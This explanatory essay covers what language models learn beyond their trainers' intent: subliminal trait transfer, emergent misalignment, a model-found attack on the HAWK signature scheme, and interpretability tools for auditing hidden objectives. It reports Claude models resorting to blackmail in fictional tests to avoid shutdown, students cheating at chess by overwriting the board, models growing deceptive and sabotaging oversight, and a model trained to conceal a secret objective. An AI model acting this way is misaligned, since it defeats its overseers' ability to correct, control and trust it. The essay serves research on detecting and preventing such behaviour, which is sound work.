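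Developers trained the models to predict text, not to identify strangers, but where a person lives affects what they write. People can detect this signal too, unlike race in an X-ray, and the researchers marked the models against answers that human readers had supplied. The models were roughly 100 times cheaper and 240 times faster. Anyone can now do to thousands of accounts what once took an investigator an evening, which makes it less safe to write under a false name.

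The researchers discovered this by asking the models questions. It would have been harder to discover by inspecting the models' internals, because a feature for "Melbourne" is harmless by itself. The risk comes from combining many harmless facts about the world with one person's comments.

### A weakness in HAWK

In July 2026 a general model found something new to experts in the field. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how Claude Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models, found a better way to attack HAWK, a digital signature scheme. A signature scheme lets a computer check that a message or website comes from its claimed source. The owner signs with a private key, and everyone else checks the signature with a public key. HAWK's designers intended it to withstand quantum computers, which could break most of the schemes in use today.

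HAWK relies on lattices, which are regular grids of points, usually in hundreds of dimensions. To recover a private key, an attacker must find the hidden transformation that turns one lattice into another. An automorphism is a symmetry of a lattice, a transformation that moves the points but leaves the lattice unchanged. For example, if you turn a grid of squares by 90 degrees about one of its points, every other point lands where another one was. Every lattice has some trivial symmetries, such as reflecting all the points through the centre.

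As The Hacker News (2026) explains, Daniël van Gent and Ludo Pulles had already shown that an attacker who had a nontrivial symmetry could reduce the problem to finding a short vector in a lattice of roughly half as many dimensions, which is much easier. They said that their work did not affect HAWK at the time because an attacker would still need a suitable symmetry, but Mythos later found one.

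HAWK-256 is a small version of HAWK that the designers published as a target for attackers. The attack cut the expected number of steps needed to recover a HAWK-256 key from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million, and it runs in a few hours. The larger versions proposed for real use are still impractical to break, but they would need keys twice as long to be as secure as people had thought.

The work took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000. The person in charge had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert on lattices, and mostly gave advice on project management, such as how to keep track of ideas. Several copies of the model worked in parallel. Two of them explored the key idea. One stopped pursuing it too early, but the other made it work, and the two eventually reached the same conclusion.

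HAWK had by then passed two rounds of expert review in a competition run by the US standards agency NIST. When NIST admitted HAWK to the third round in May 2026, it warned that the scheme's security assumptions were relatively novel and needed fuller study, according to a message in *Announcement of the 3rd Round Onramp Candidates* (2026), a discussion on NIST's public mailing list. Anthropic told the designers about the attack in June and published it on July 28. The designers withdrew HAWK the next day. They explain on their website, Hawk, that simple repairs such as doubling the parameters would make the scheme uncompetitive with other lattice schemes.

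Nobody had to look inside Mythos to learn of the discovery or to trust it. The model's output described the attack, and anyone could pick a random key, run the code and see whether it recovered the key. Mythos also improved an attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind, but this result was harder to check. The attack takes far too much computation to run, so people had to check the reasoning on paper. Mythos took about a week to find the improvement, and two researchers took nearly a month to become confident that it was right. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a blog post by a cryptography researcher, argues that verification is now the bottleneck, because models are even better at producing results that look right than at producing results that are right. Machine-checked proofs can help, though people still have to check that the theorem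 is the one they care about.

### Can a system know more than the people it learned from?

Some people object that a system trained on human data can only repeat what people already know. On this view, the first premise exaggerates the danger, because everything a model contains is already recorded somewhere.

The HAWK attack is hard to square with this. Mythos had learned from human writing, yet the designers and the reviewers had missed the weakness. A defender of the objection could point out that the model used familiar tools, and *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* agrees that it invented no fundamentally new mathematics. But a good deal of human research also consists of applying known tools more thoroughly than anyone has before. If that counts as repeating what people know, then the objection offers no reassurance, because a model could "repeat" its way to breaking a code.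 (AlphaZero is no help in answering the objection, since it didn't learn from human games.)

Another problem with the objection is that much human data records what happened rather than what people believe, and it can contain patterns that the people keeping the records never noticed. *How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?*, on the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a book that warns against building superhuman AI, gives the example of the astronomer Tycho Brahe. In the late 1500s Brahe carefully recorded the positions of the planets, but he never worked out the laws they followed. Johannes Kepler later used Brahe's records to discover that planets move in ellipses.

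Suppose we trained a model to predict the next position of Mars in Brahe's journal. Training would strengthen whatever in the model helped it anticipate when Mars would seem to stop and move backwards across the sky. To predict Brahe's notes very accurately, the model would have to capture something about the planets that Brahe did not know. Similarly, the hospitals' records showed that asthmatic patients with pneumonia were surviving unusually often, although nobody there had written that down.

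The example shows only that a model could surpass its sources. *If Anyone Builds It* also mentions studies in which language models trained on the paths of orbiting bodies failed to apply Newton's mechanics. So a model can have the right data and still miss the law behind it. A model also cannot recover a fact that left no trace in anything it has seen. But a model with a computer can learn from more than its training data. Mythos, for example, ran experiments and learned from the results.

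### Shortcuts, hidden signals and new knowledge

The risks of an unexpected finding depend on whether it is a shortcut, a real signal that people can't see, or knowledge that nobody had before.

A shortcut is dangerous because it stops working. The asthma rule is unusual because using the model would itself have removed the intensive care that made the rule true. Ordinary test scores can't reveal such a problem, but doctors can recognise the rule as absurd once they see it. Inspection therefore helps most with shortcuts, provided someone can express what the model has learned in terms an expert understands.

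A hidden signal is dangerous because a model can rely on it and still perform well. If a diagnostic model did rely on race, it might score well at many hospitals, and a radiologist looking at the same images would have no way to notice. Researchers have had little success finding the cue by examining the images or the networks. They can compare error rates between groups, but only if somebody thought to record which group each patient belongs to.

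When new knowledge is dangerous, it is because it is correct. If banks had already been using HAWK, the attack would have been harmful because it worked, and understanding Mythos better would not have made it less so. Inspecting the model before release would probably not have revealed the attack either. As far as anyone knows, the attack was not in the weights, since Mythos worked it out over 60 hours using published papers and software. At best, an inspector might have found that the model was good enough at mathematics to attempt such an attack, which would have been easier to learn by giving it some hard problems.

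## Can a model pick up aims and habits that its trainers did not intend?

A disposition, unlike the asthma rule or the attack on HAWK, is a tendency to act, and it matters most when a system acts on its own. A chatbot that tends to deceive people gives its users bad advice, which they may ignore, but an agent with the same tendency and access to a company's email can send deceptive messages itself.

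Developers usually try to give a model good dispositions by training it on examples of good behaviour. The first premise holds here only if models also acquire dispositions that nobody meant to teach. Much of the evidence comes from experiments in which researchers exactly control the training data, which also makes the data unlike what companies normally use.

### Traits that pass through lists of numbers

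In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that a model can pick up a trait from another model's output even when the output has nothing to do with the trait. They called this subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment in five steps:

1. They gave one copy of a language model, the teacher, a standing instruction to love cats and think about them all the time.
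2. They asked the teacher to continue lists of random three-digit numbers, such as 845, 778, 982.
3. They discarded every answer that contained anything except numbers and separators, and kept 10,000 of the rest.
4. They fine-tuned a second copy, the student, on those answers, without the instruction about cats. (Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model, usually on a small dataset.)
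5. They asked the student questions such as what its favourite animal was.

The student often named the teacher's animal. In one version of the experiment, which used wolves instead of cats, the share of answers that mentioned wolves rose from 9% to 50%.

A trait normally passes from teacher to student only if both start from the same model. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond Owls* that, in the original experiments, a preference for owls passed between copies of one model but not from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to Alibaba's Qwen.

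The salary model shows why the starting point matters. Suppose teacher and student both start with *a* = 1 and *b* = 1, and some training then gives the teacher a trait, which here is the change in its weights to 1.2 and 1.1. The student learns to copy the teacher's output on an input that has nothing to do with salaries, such as 3 and −5. The teacher's output is 1.2 × 3 − 1.1 × 5, or −1.9, and the student's is −2, which is 0.1 too low. Training moves each weight in proportion to the error times its input, so *a* goes up a little and *b* goes down a little. This moves *b* away from the teacher's value, but the change to *a* more than makes up for it, so the student ends up slightly closer to the teacher.

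The same thing happens with any input. If we multiply the student's change to each weight by the teacher's change to that weight and add the results, a positive total means that the student has moved in the teacher's direction. For inputs *x* and *y*, the student's error is 0.2*x* + 0.1*y*, and the total is that error squared times a positive number, so it can't be negative. But this isn't guaranteed if the student starts with different weights than the teacher started with. If the student starts with *a* = 1.5 and *b* = 1, then for *x* = *y* = 1 its output is 2.5 and the teacher's is 2.3. Training then lowers both weights, although the trait consists of raising both.

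Cloud and colleagues proved a similar theorem for neural networks. Suppose the teacher and student start with the same weights, and the teacher takes a small training step. If the student then takes one small step of copying the teacher, on any inputs, that step won't move it away from what the teacher learned. The theorem gives no estimate of how strong the trait will be after thousands of steps.

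*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia et al., 2026) traces the effect inside two small models. Telling the teacher to love an animal shifts its activations in a particular direction. Because the same activations feed every output, the shift also slightly changes which digits the teacher produces. A student that learns to reproduce those digits acquires the shift, which then affects its answers about animals too. When the researchers removed this direction from the teacher while it was producing the numbers, almost none of the trait passed to the student. Different kinds of model represent concepts differently, which would explain why traits don't easily pass between them. The theory also predicts which traits will pass. Adding the direction by hand never made the model favour raccoons, rabbits, giraffes or frogs, and the students didn't pick up those preferences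 either.

Researchers disagree about how fragile the effect is. Most experiments on open models use LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that saves computation by freezing the original weights and training a small add-on. Nief and colleagues found that the effect was strongest with a medium-sized add-on and vanished when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the opening message. The student that mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers was given the same opening message as in fine-tuning ("You are Qwen..."). Without that message, the figure was 13%. However, *Subliminal Steering* (2026) reports that a trait can pass to the student even when researchers train all the weights, provided they create the teacher by changing its activations directly instead of instructing it in words. So the effect can occur without LoRA, though it may then need a stronger signal.

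More worrying traits than a fondness for wolves can pass between models in the same way. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned a teacher to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a female name, then trained a student on its number sequences. The student answered in French to 23.5% of prompts with a female name and to none with a male name. Another teacher cheated at chess, for instance by overwriting the position on the board. Students trained on its numbers tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model. The researchers also gave these students the teacher's probabilities for other possible next fragments, so the students did not learn from the numbers alone. In a harder test, the skill was predicting the outputs of a random network. Training on the teacher's text alone passed on the format of the answers but not the skill.

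Checking those lists of numbers for signs of cheating would have revealed nothing. Ordinary prose can hide a trait too. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) reports that preferences for animals passed through faithful paraphrases, strongly for two of the five animals and weakly or not at all for the others. Traits can also pass through scores. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a judge model with a hidden preference did nothing but score the student's own answers, yet training the student to earn high scores passed the preference on. The researchers did not detect this transfer when the judge was built on a different model from the student.

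Reading the data is therefore a weak check on what a model will learn from another model's output. But developers can reduce the risk without looking inside either model. They can record which model wrote or scored the data, and choose one unrelated to the student. This defence is incomplete, because *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) cites work in which traits passed between different models when the prompts covered a broad range of subjects. Developers can also question the student after training. Questioning easily reveals a favourite animal, but they would discover the French rule only if they thought to compare female names with male ones.

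### From insecure code to bank robbery

A model can also develop a much broader disposition than its training examples display. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 programming requests paired with answers that each contained a security flaw the user hadn't asked for and wasn't warned about. Afterwards the model praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations that had nothing to do with programming. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. As a control, they trained models on requests that asked for insecure code for educational purposes, and those models seemed to behave normally.

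In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) reproduced the effect at OpenAI and extended it to bad advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. They trained models on bad answers to about 6,000 questions in each field, then asked the models 44 unrelated questions. One model trained on bad advice about cars suggested that someone who needed money quickly rob a bank. Training on correct code or correct advice did not have this effect.

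The effect also appeared when the researchers gave a reasoning model no bad answers to copy. The model wrote its own answers, and a grader rewarded the wrong ones. A grade carries much less information than a written answer, so the researchers suspected that training was strengthening something already in the model.

The researchers used a sparse autoencoder to compare GPT-4o's activations before and after fine-tuning. From 2.1 million features, they picked the 1,000 whose activity had increased most and tested whether turning each one up or down changed the model's behaviour. The feature with the strongest effect, which they named "toxic persona", was most active on speech by morally questionable characters. Turning it up made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and turning it down made the misaligned models behave better. Several of the other strong features concerned sarcasm.

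This suggests a simple explanation. During its original training, a model learns to imitate many kinds of character, including villains and satirists who might give terrible car advice. Strengthening such a character is an efficient way to make that advice more likely, but it also strengthens the character's other habits, including a fondness for crime. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open-weight models (models that anyone can download). When they searched a million web documents for text connected with those features, they found recurring stories about villains and domination.

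The features also gave an early warning. When only 5% of the training answers were bad, the toxic persona feature was already noticeably more active, although testing with the 44 questions still revealed no misalignment. Defenders of line 4 hope for this kind of advantage. However, the researchers chose the feature because they already knew about the misbehaviour and had questions that reliably produced it, whereas an auditor looking for an unknown fault would lack both that knowledge and those questions.

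Better questions might have caught the problem too. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, trained models on insecure code mixed with good answers to ordinary questions. Even when the code made up 90% of the mixture, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of the usual test questions. When the researchers asked for the answer in a format that resembled code, the figure rose to 25%. This format also revealed misalignment in models whose training mixture contained just 5% insecure code. The researchers then retested the "educational" control, which had helped to define the effect, and found some hidden misalignment there too. GPT-4.1 trained on that data was misaligned when the test questions contained cues from the training prompts.

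Such cues can arise by accident. In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which contained poison. All the poisonous recipes were for fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to someone bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers to someone bored on a fishing trip were misaligned. A company that accidentally collected some bad examples from a single source might end up with a similar problem, and might never think to test the topic that triggers it.

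### How easily does the bad character go away?

Wang and colleagues trained a model on insecure code, then found that further training on about 120 examples of secure code reduced its misaligned answers to 0.1%. Correct health advice worked nearly as well, reducing them to 0.5%. A small amount of good data at the end of training might therefore remove a bad disposition that nobody had noticed.

Later work casts doubt on how quickly and completely retraining removes misalignment. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model alternately on risky and safe financial advice. At first, 40 safe examples seemed to realign the model, and further training on risky advice had little effect. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers made the lengths similar, most of the rapid recovery disappeared, and they could misalign the model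 again. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned misaligned models on as many as 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless conversation. The models then passed the usual tests, but still gave misaligned answers when the prompt resembled code.

It is also unclear how widespread emergent misalignment is. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes it as robust across model families and sizes, and notes that researchers still disagree about why it spreads so far beyond the training examples. But *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites an attempt by Schreiber and Goldstein to reproduce it in 12 open-weight models. They found it consistently in only two, and mainly in the largest models. The effect clearly exists, but someone who fine-tunes a model on a bad dataset can't yet predict whether it will appear.

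These experiments also use datasets with far more bad answers than most developers would tolerate. In Wang and colleagues' mixtures, misalignment appeared in the tests when 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad. Their more natural experiments had milder results. When they fine-tuned GPT-4o on ordinary human-written text, it became broadly misaligned only if it was slightly incoherent or had been slightly misaligned to begin with. A model that learned to cheat on real programming tasks did not become broadly misaligned, but it did become more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight. The cheating case matters more for deployment than the bank robbery example, because developers do reward models for solving programming tasks, and tasks that nobody can cheat on are hard to write.

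### Facts that no document states

Some information is spread so thinly through the training data that no single document reveals it. In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on statements about the distance or direction from an unknown place, "City 50337", to cities it had already learned about. One statement put the place 16,900 km from Sydney. The model could then identify City 50337 as Paris, say that it was in France and name a typical food there, though it had seen no examples of such questions.

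This is possible because one distance places the unknown city somewhere on a circle around a known one, a second circle crosses the first at two points at most, and a third usually picks out one of them. The researchers used only known cities at least 2,000 km away, added errors to the distances, and trained the model on about 5,000 statements for each of five unknown places. When they put up to 200 of the statements into a prompt instead of training on them, the model essentially failed. It seemed to have worked out the location during training, without producing any readable reasoning.

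Other models in the study learned from individual coin flips that the coin was biased, or worked out a mathematical function from examples of its inputs and outputs. The ability was unreliable, and the models failed to work out some functions. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5, and today's models are far more capable than either, so these failures are poor evidence about what current systems can do.

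The researchers were mainly concerned about dangerous knowledge. Even if a developer deleted every document that explains how to make a pathogen, a model might still reconstruct the method from ordinary laboratory protocols. But scattered evidence can also affect how a model tends to behave. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) cites evidence that models can describe a behaviour they learned in fine-tuning, even though no training document described it. If a model can infer its own behaviour from examples, it might also infer how AI systems usually behave, and act accordingly.

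### Training good dispositions on purpose

Something like this may have happened to Claude. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated why Claude 4 models sometimes resorted to blackmail in fictional tests, for example to stop engineers from shutting them down. They considered whether training had accidentally rewarded this behaviour, but concluded that the main cause was that nearly all the safety training had taken place in ordinary chat. When a model had to act as an agent, it fell back on what it had learned from its original data, which included a lot of science fiction about badly behaved AI.

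The researchers' evidence was indirect, since they did not trace the blackmail through the network. Claude behaved worse when the AI in the test had a name other than Claude, and training on new stories about well-behaved AI systems made it behave better, even though the stories were not about blackmail. This fits the idea that a model learns a range of characters and that training makes some of them more likely to appear. The researchers say they don't fully understand why some of their methods work.

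They then tested several ways of training the tendency away. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of cases, averaged over tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime. Training it on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the AI behaved well reduced the rate only to 15%. When the AI in the training examples also explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%, and a larger set of such examples reduced it to about 1%.

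A much smaller dataset did equally well. In it, a user faced an ethical dilemma and Claude gave advice, so Claude itself never had to resist temptation. The crucial step was to have Claude revise its advice to fit its constitution, Anthropic's account of how Claude should behave. Without that revision, the rate was 19%. In a separate experiment, training on documents about the constitution and on stories about admirable AI systems reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%. The benefits of the constitution training lasted through later reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards.

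In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) also found broad benefits. They had AI agents design training methods to reduce ten problems, including deception and sycophancy. The best methods worked on a test that the agents had not used, in longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. But researchers already knew how to measure all ten problems.

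Anthropic's interpretability team was less optimistic in December 2026. Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is consistent with the May results, which compared many datasets, including several that barely worked. Training on good behaviour can generalize very widely, but developers can't tell in advance which training will. For example, a dataset of 10,000 correct refusals was much less effective against blackmail than a collection of advice to troubled users, although the refusals look like the better choice.

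A developer can also make a test less reliable by training a model on scenarios that resemble it. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios similar to its blackmail test, and the model's blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But in situations very different from those scenarios, the model still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had not trained on them.

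## How well can current tools show what a model has learned?

The researchers who investigated Claude's blackmail had to infer its cause by changing the training data and observing the effect on the model's behaviour. Reading the cause from inside the model would have been more direct, and several tools now allow something like this. Most of them analyse activations, so they reveal something the model has learned only when the text it is processing activates it. If a model misbehaves only in conversations about fish, an auditor who never gives it a text about fish will probably miss the problem.

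### Sparse autoencoders

In a large model, an activation is a list of thousands of numbers. A sparse autoencoder rewrites this list as a sum of a few features, each multiplied by a strength. Training chooses the features, and the rule for picking among them, by reducing

loss = squared error + λ × total strength

The squared error measures how far the sum is from the original activation. The researchers set λ, and a higher value makes the autoencoder use fewer features.

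Suppose an activation has only two numbers, (3, 4), and the autoencoder has learned three features: "rabbit" (1, 0), "carrot" (0, 1) and "rhyme" (0.6, 0.8). Both 3 × rabbit + 4 × carrot and 5 × rhyme equal the activation exactly, but the first has a total strength of 7 and the second has a total strength of 5, so the penalty on strength favours "rhyme". If the network had really computed "rabbit" and "carrot" separately, the autoencoder would rebuild the activation almost perfectly but misidentify the features the network used.

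The penalty also makes the autoencoder underestimate how strong each feature is. If λ is 0.1, the loss in this example is lowest at 4.95 × rhyme, not 5 × rhyme. *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues) presents a version that reduces this bias, but doesn't settle which features are the real ones.

Wrong accounts of what a model has learned seem to be common. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested four leading sparse autoencoder designs on artificial data generated from features they had chosen, so they knew which features the designs should recover. Three of the four recovered only 7–9% of these features, even though their reconstructions captured about 71% of the variation in the data.

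Features can also be real without being the best tool for a job. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried using them to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including kinds of prompt missing from the training data. Probes, which are simple classifiers that detect one property from a model's activations, did better and took little compute, so the team decided to put less effort into basic research on sparse autoencoders. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) report in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that sparse autoencoders at first looked promising for spotting misleading correlations and poor-quality datasets, but simpler methods did about as well.

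These comparisons favour probes in one respect, because researchers can train a probe only for something they have already thought of. A sparse autoencoder might reveal a feature that nobody was looking for, as OpenAI's did with the "toxic persona". The negative results are therefore a good reason not to use sparse autoencoders to look for a known danger, but they are weaker evidence of how well sparse autoencoders find unknown ones.

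### How a natural language autoencoder works

A natural language autoencoder describes an activation in prose instead of choosing features from a list. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, developed the method at Anthropic. They start with three copies of the same language model:

- The target is the model they want to understand. Its weights stay frozen.
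- The verbaliser receives one of the target's activations, inserted into its prompt where a word would normally go, and writes a description of it.
- The reconstructor, which is a copy of only the earlier layers, reads the description and tries to produce the original activation. It sees nothing else.

If *h* is the original activation, *z* is the description and *R*(*z*) is the reconstructor's attempt, the loss is the average of

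‖*h* − *R*(*z*)‖²

To calculate the error, the researchers subtract one list of numbers from the other, square each difference and add up the squares. For example, if *h* is (0.6, 0.8) and the reconstruction is (0.5, 0.7), the error is 0.01 + 0.01, or 0.02. They hope that the verbaliser can keep this error low only by writing down what the activation contains.

At first the verbaliser writes nonsense, because it has never been given an activation in place of a word. So the researchers begin with supervised training. They cut off snippets of text at random points and ask Claude Opus 4.5 what a language model must be "thinking about" at that point. Claude sees only the text, so its answers are guesses. They then train the verbaliser to produce each guess from the matching activation, and the reconstructor to produce the activation from the guess.

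After that, no one supplies any more descriptions. Each step of the main training goes like this:

1. The target reads some text, and the researchers record an activation.
2. The verbaliser writes several different descriptions of it.
3. The reconstructor turns each description back into an activation, which gives each description an error.
4. Reinforcement learning makes the verbaliser more likely to write descriptions like those with small errors, and less likely to write ones like those with large errors.
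5. Meanwhile, the reconstructor's weights move a little in whichever direction reduces its errors, just as the weights did in the salary model.

The verbaliser needs reinforcement learning because it chooses words, which can't be adjusted by small amounts. Training can change a weight from 1 to 1.128 and measure whether the error falls, but it can't move "rabbit" slightly towards "mouse". It has to try whole descriptions and reward the better ones.

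The loss doesn't require the descriptions to make sense. In early experiments without the supervised start, some runs turned into garbled text while the reconstructions kept improving. The researchers therefore also penalise the verbaliser for drifting too far from its initial way of writing. To check whether the two models had developed a private code, they paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points or translated them into French. These changes hardly affected the reconstructions, so most of the useful information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

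### Rebuilding an activation is not the same as describing it

Researchers report the quality of the reconstructions as the fraction of variance explained, or FVE:

FVE = 1 − (average error of the reconstructions ÷ average error of always guessing the mean activation)

If always guessing the mean gives an average error of 0.50 and the reconstructor's average error is 0.15, the FVE is 0.70. A perfect reconstructor would score 1. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' autoencoders usually scored 0.3 to 0.4 after the supervised start and 0.6 to 0.8 after reinforcement learning. *Fixing rewards for NLA to reduce confabulation*, an independent check of versions that Anthropic had released publicly, reported an FVE of 0.712 on text held back from training.

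An FVE of 0.7 does not mean 70% of a description is true. Imagine a verbaliser that writes "this is about dogs" whenever the text is a recipe, and "this is a recipe" whenever the text is about dogs. The reconstructor would learn the swap, and its error would be as low as if every description were correct. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that this is a general problem, because a sentence can contain enough information to identify an activation while being wrong about what the activation does. An FVE of 0.7 also does not mean the description covers 70% of what an auditor cares about. A plan to deceive the user might take up a very small part of the activation, so leaving it out would barely affect the score.

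*How robust are natural language autoencoders* came close to testing such a swap. The researchers trained two autoencoders on a small Qwen model, and for one of them they asked Claude to make its initial guesses false. At the end of training, 99.3% of that autoencoder's statements were still implausible, yet it reached an FVE of 0.68, compared with 0.70 for the normal one. This may be because Claude almost always quoted the last word of the snippet correctly, even when it invented the rest of its guess. Another autoencoder, which learned only from Claude's comments on the end of each snippet, reached 0.67.

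Even in the normal version, reinforcement learning reduced the share of plausible statements from 21% after the supervised start to 7.6%. The Qwen model was small and fairly old, and the researchers used a fifth as many documents as Anthropic had. Anthropic's autoencoder for Claude Opus 4.6 made much more accurate statements, but its FVE was lower, at 0.61. So a higher FVE is a poor reason to trust one autoencoder over another.

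Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, found a similar mismatch within a single training run. Their work isn't independent, since Mossing works at Anthropic and helped develop the method. They scored descriptions on several tasks that resemble an audit, and all the scores rose sharply in the first 100 rounds of reinforcement learning. After that, the descriptions became less useful for working out when a passage was written or how the model had solved a maths problem, even as the reconstructions kept improving. The verbaliser may have used more of its limited space for details that help to rebuild the activation but are of little use to an auditor.

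### Why Claude answered in Russian

The best example of these tools showing what a model learned from its data involves an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Spanish, Arabic or another language. One user wrote in English about drinking vodka at three in the morning, and Claude replied entirely in Russian.

The word "vodka" does not seem to explain why Claude answered in Russian. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues read the descriptions of Claude's activations, they found references to Russian well before that word, and Claude still answered in Russian when they replaced it with "champagne". Claude seemed to have picked up on subtle cues and become fixed on the idea that the user was really a Russian speaker.

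They then studied five conversations in which Claude switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish. A program counted how often the descriptions mentioned each language. References to the language Claude eventually used appeared long before it wrote anything in that language, while references to other foreign languages stayed near zero. This makes it unlikely that the verbaliser simply tended to mention foreign languages.

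The pattern suggested that someone had collected conversations in Russian and translated the prompts into English, but had forgotten to translate the answers. A model trained on these examples would have to predict a Russian answer from an English prompt. It could do this well only by noticing small signs that the prompt was originally written in Russian, such as an unusual turn of phrase. The researchers searched the training data and found such examples.

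Claude had therefore learned a cue that was correct in the faulty examples and wrong for people who simply wrote in English. This resembles the invoice model's reliance on arrival time, except that nobody had thought of the cue in advance. The tool's contribution was to suggest what to look for. Proving that the faulty examples caused the problem would require retraining the model without them. But finding them supports the hypothesis, which had predicted this odd kind of mistake in the data.

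It's harder to say how much the tool was needed, because ordinary use of the model had already revealed the fault. Anyone who saw Claude answering in Russian could have searched the training data for English prompts with answers in other languages, and a simple language detector would have found them. The descriptions probably saved time, though, and they explained why Claude answered one user in Russian and another in Korean.

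### Looking for a hidden objective

In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues set up a harder test, in which the auditors didn't know what was wrong with the model. They gave a version of Claude a secret objective and asked four teams to find it. To create this objective, they first trained the model on documents about an invented research paper, which reported 52 biases shared by all reward models, the programs that grade another model's answers during training. For example, reward models supposedly give higher scores to recipes that include chocolate and lower scores to answers that tell people to see a doctor. They then trained the model to act on 47 of these biases and hide the reason.

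Three of the teams had the model's weights and its training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth team, which could only talk to the model, failed. Because the successful teams had both the weights and the data, the experiment doesn't show how much white-box access helped on its own. Later work suggested that the data mattered a great deal. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, Trenton Bricken and colleagues gave the same task to AI agents, which could succeed with a sparse autoencoder trained on the misaligned model's own data, but not with one trained on text without the invented documents. The first kind of autoencoder may have worked mainly as a complicated way of searching the training data.

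Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the audit in 2026, using as the auditor an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 that could question the model and use tools. This time the researchers trained both the sparse autoencoder and the natural language autoencoder on general text that did not include the invented documents. But the verbaliser and reconstructor started as copies of the misaligned model, so their weights already contained some trace of what it had read.

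In Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), an agent succeeded if it discovered that the model represented its own behavior as exploiting errors in reward models. Agents with the new tool succeeded 12–15% of the time without access to the training data, while agents without the tool succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical success, the agent asked the model for a recipe, noticed that it included chocolate, and then found that descriptions of the model's activations referred to "known reward model biases". The sparse autoencoder had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for the idea that connected the chocolate to the model's other habits.

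A success rate of 12–15% is low for a single audit, but agents are cheap to rerun. If each run is independent and has a 13% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 20 runs is about 94%. If each run has a 3% chance, that figure is at most 46%. At 13%, an average of two or three of the 20 reports would be correct, and someone would still have to identify them, perhaps by checking whether the model showed other behaviours that each report predicted.

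When the agents could search the text from the first stage of training, the new tool gave them no advantage. They often searched for "reward model" and found the invented paper almost immediately. The tool also didn't help agents find significantly more of the model's odd habits. It mainly helped them see what the habits had in common.

The result also depended on which layer of the network the researchers examined. They used one just before the middle, where earlier work on this model had already found a feature for reward-model bias. Natural language autoencoders trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through, the depth the researchers used for most of their other tests, produced text that often mentioned particular biases but never the reward models. In a real audit, nobody would know in advance which layer to choose, so the auditors would have to train and run the tool on several layers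 and then interpret the differences.

### Which statements can people trust?

The descriptions often contain false statements about the text that the target model is reading. In one test with a text about Korean historical records, the description named a chronicle that the text did not mention. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* gives Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.6, in which 64% of statements about themes were accurate, compared with 28% of those about people or other named things and 24% of those about details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore read the descriptions mainly for their themes. They also found that a statement is more likely to be true if it recurs in the descriptions of several neighbouring words.

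Bazzani and Mossing reduced the errors by adding a short final stage of training, in which another model rewarded true statements about the text and penalised false ones. When they applied this reward throughout training instead, the descriptions became vague and full of hedging.

Auditors can compare statements about a text with the text, but they are more interested in what the model believes or intends, and they have nothing to compare those statements with. For example, researchers have used the descriptions to look for signs that a model recognises a test without saying so, but nobody can observe that recognition directly. The verbaliser is also a capable language model, so it could infer something plausible from an activation that doesn't contain it. The accuracy figures for themes and details don't show how often this happens.

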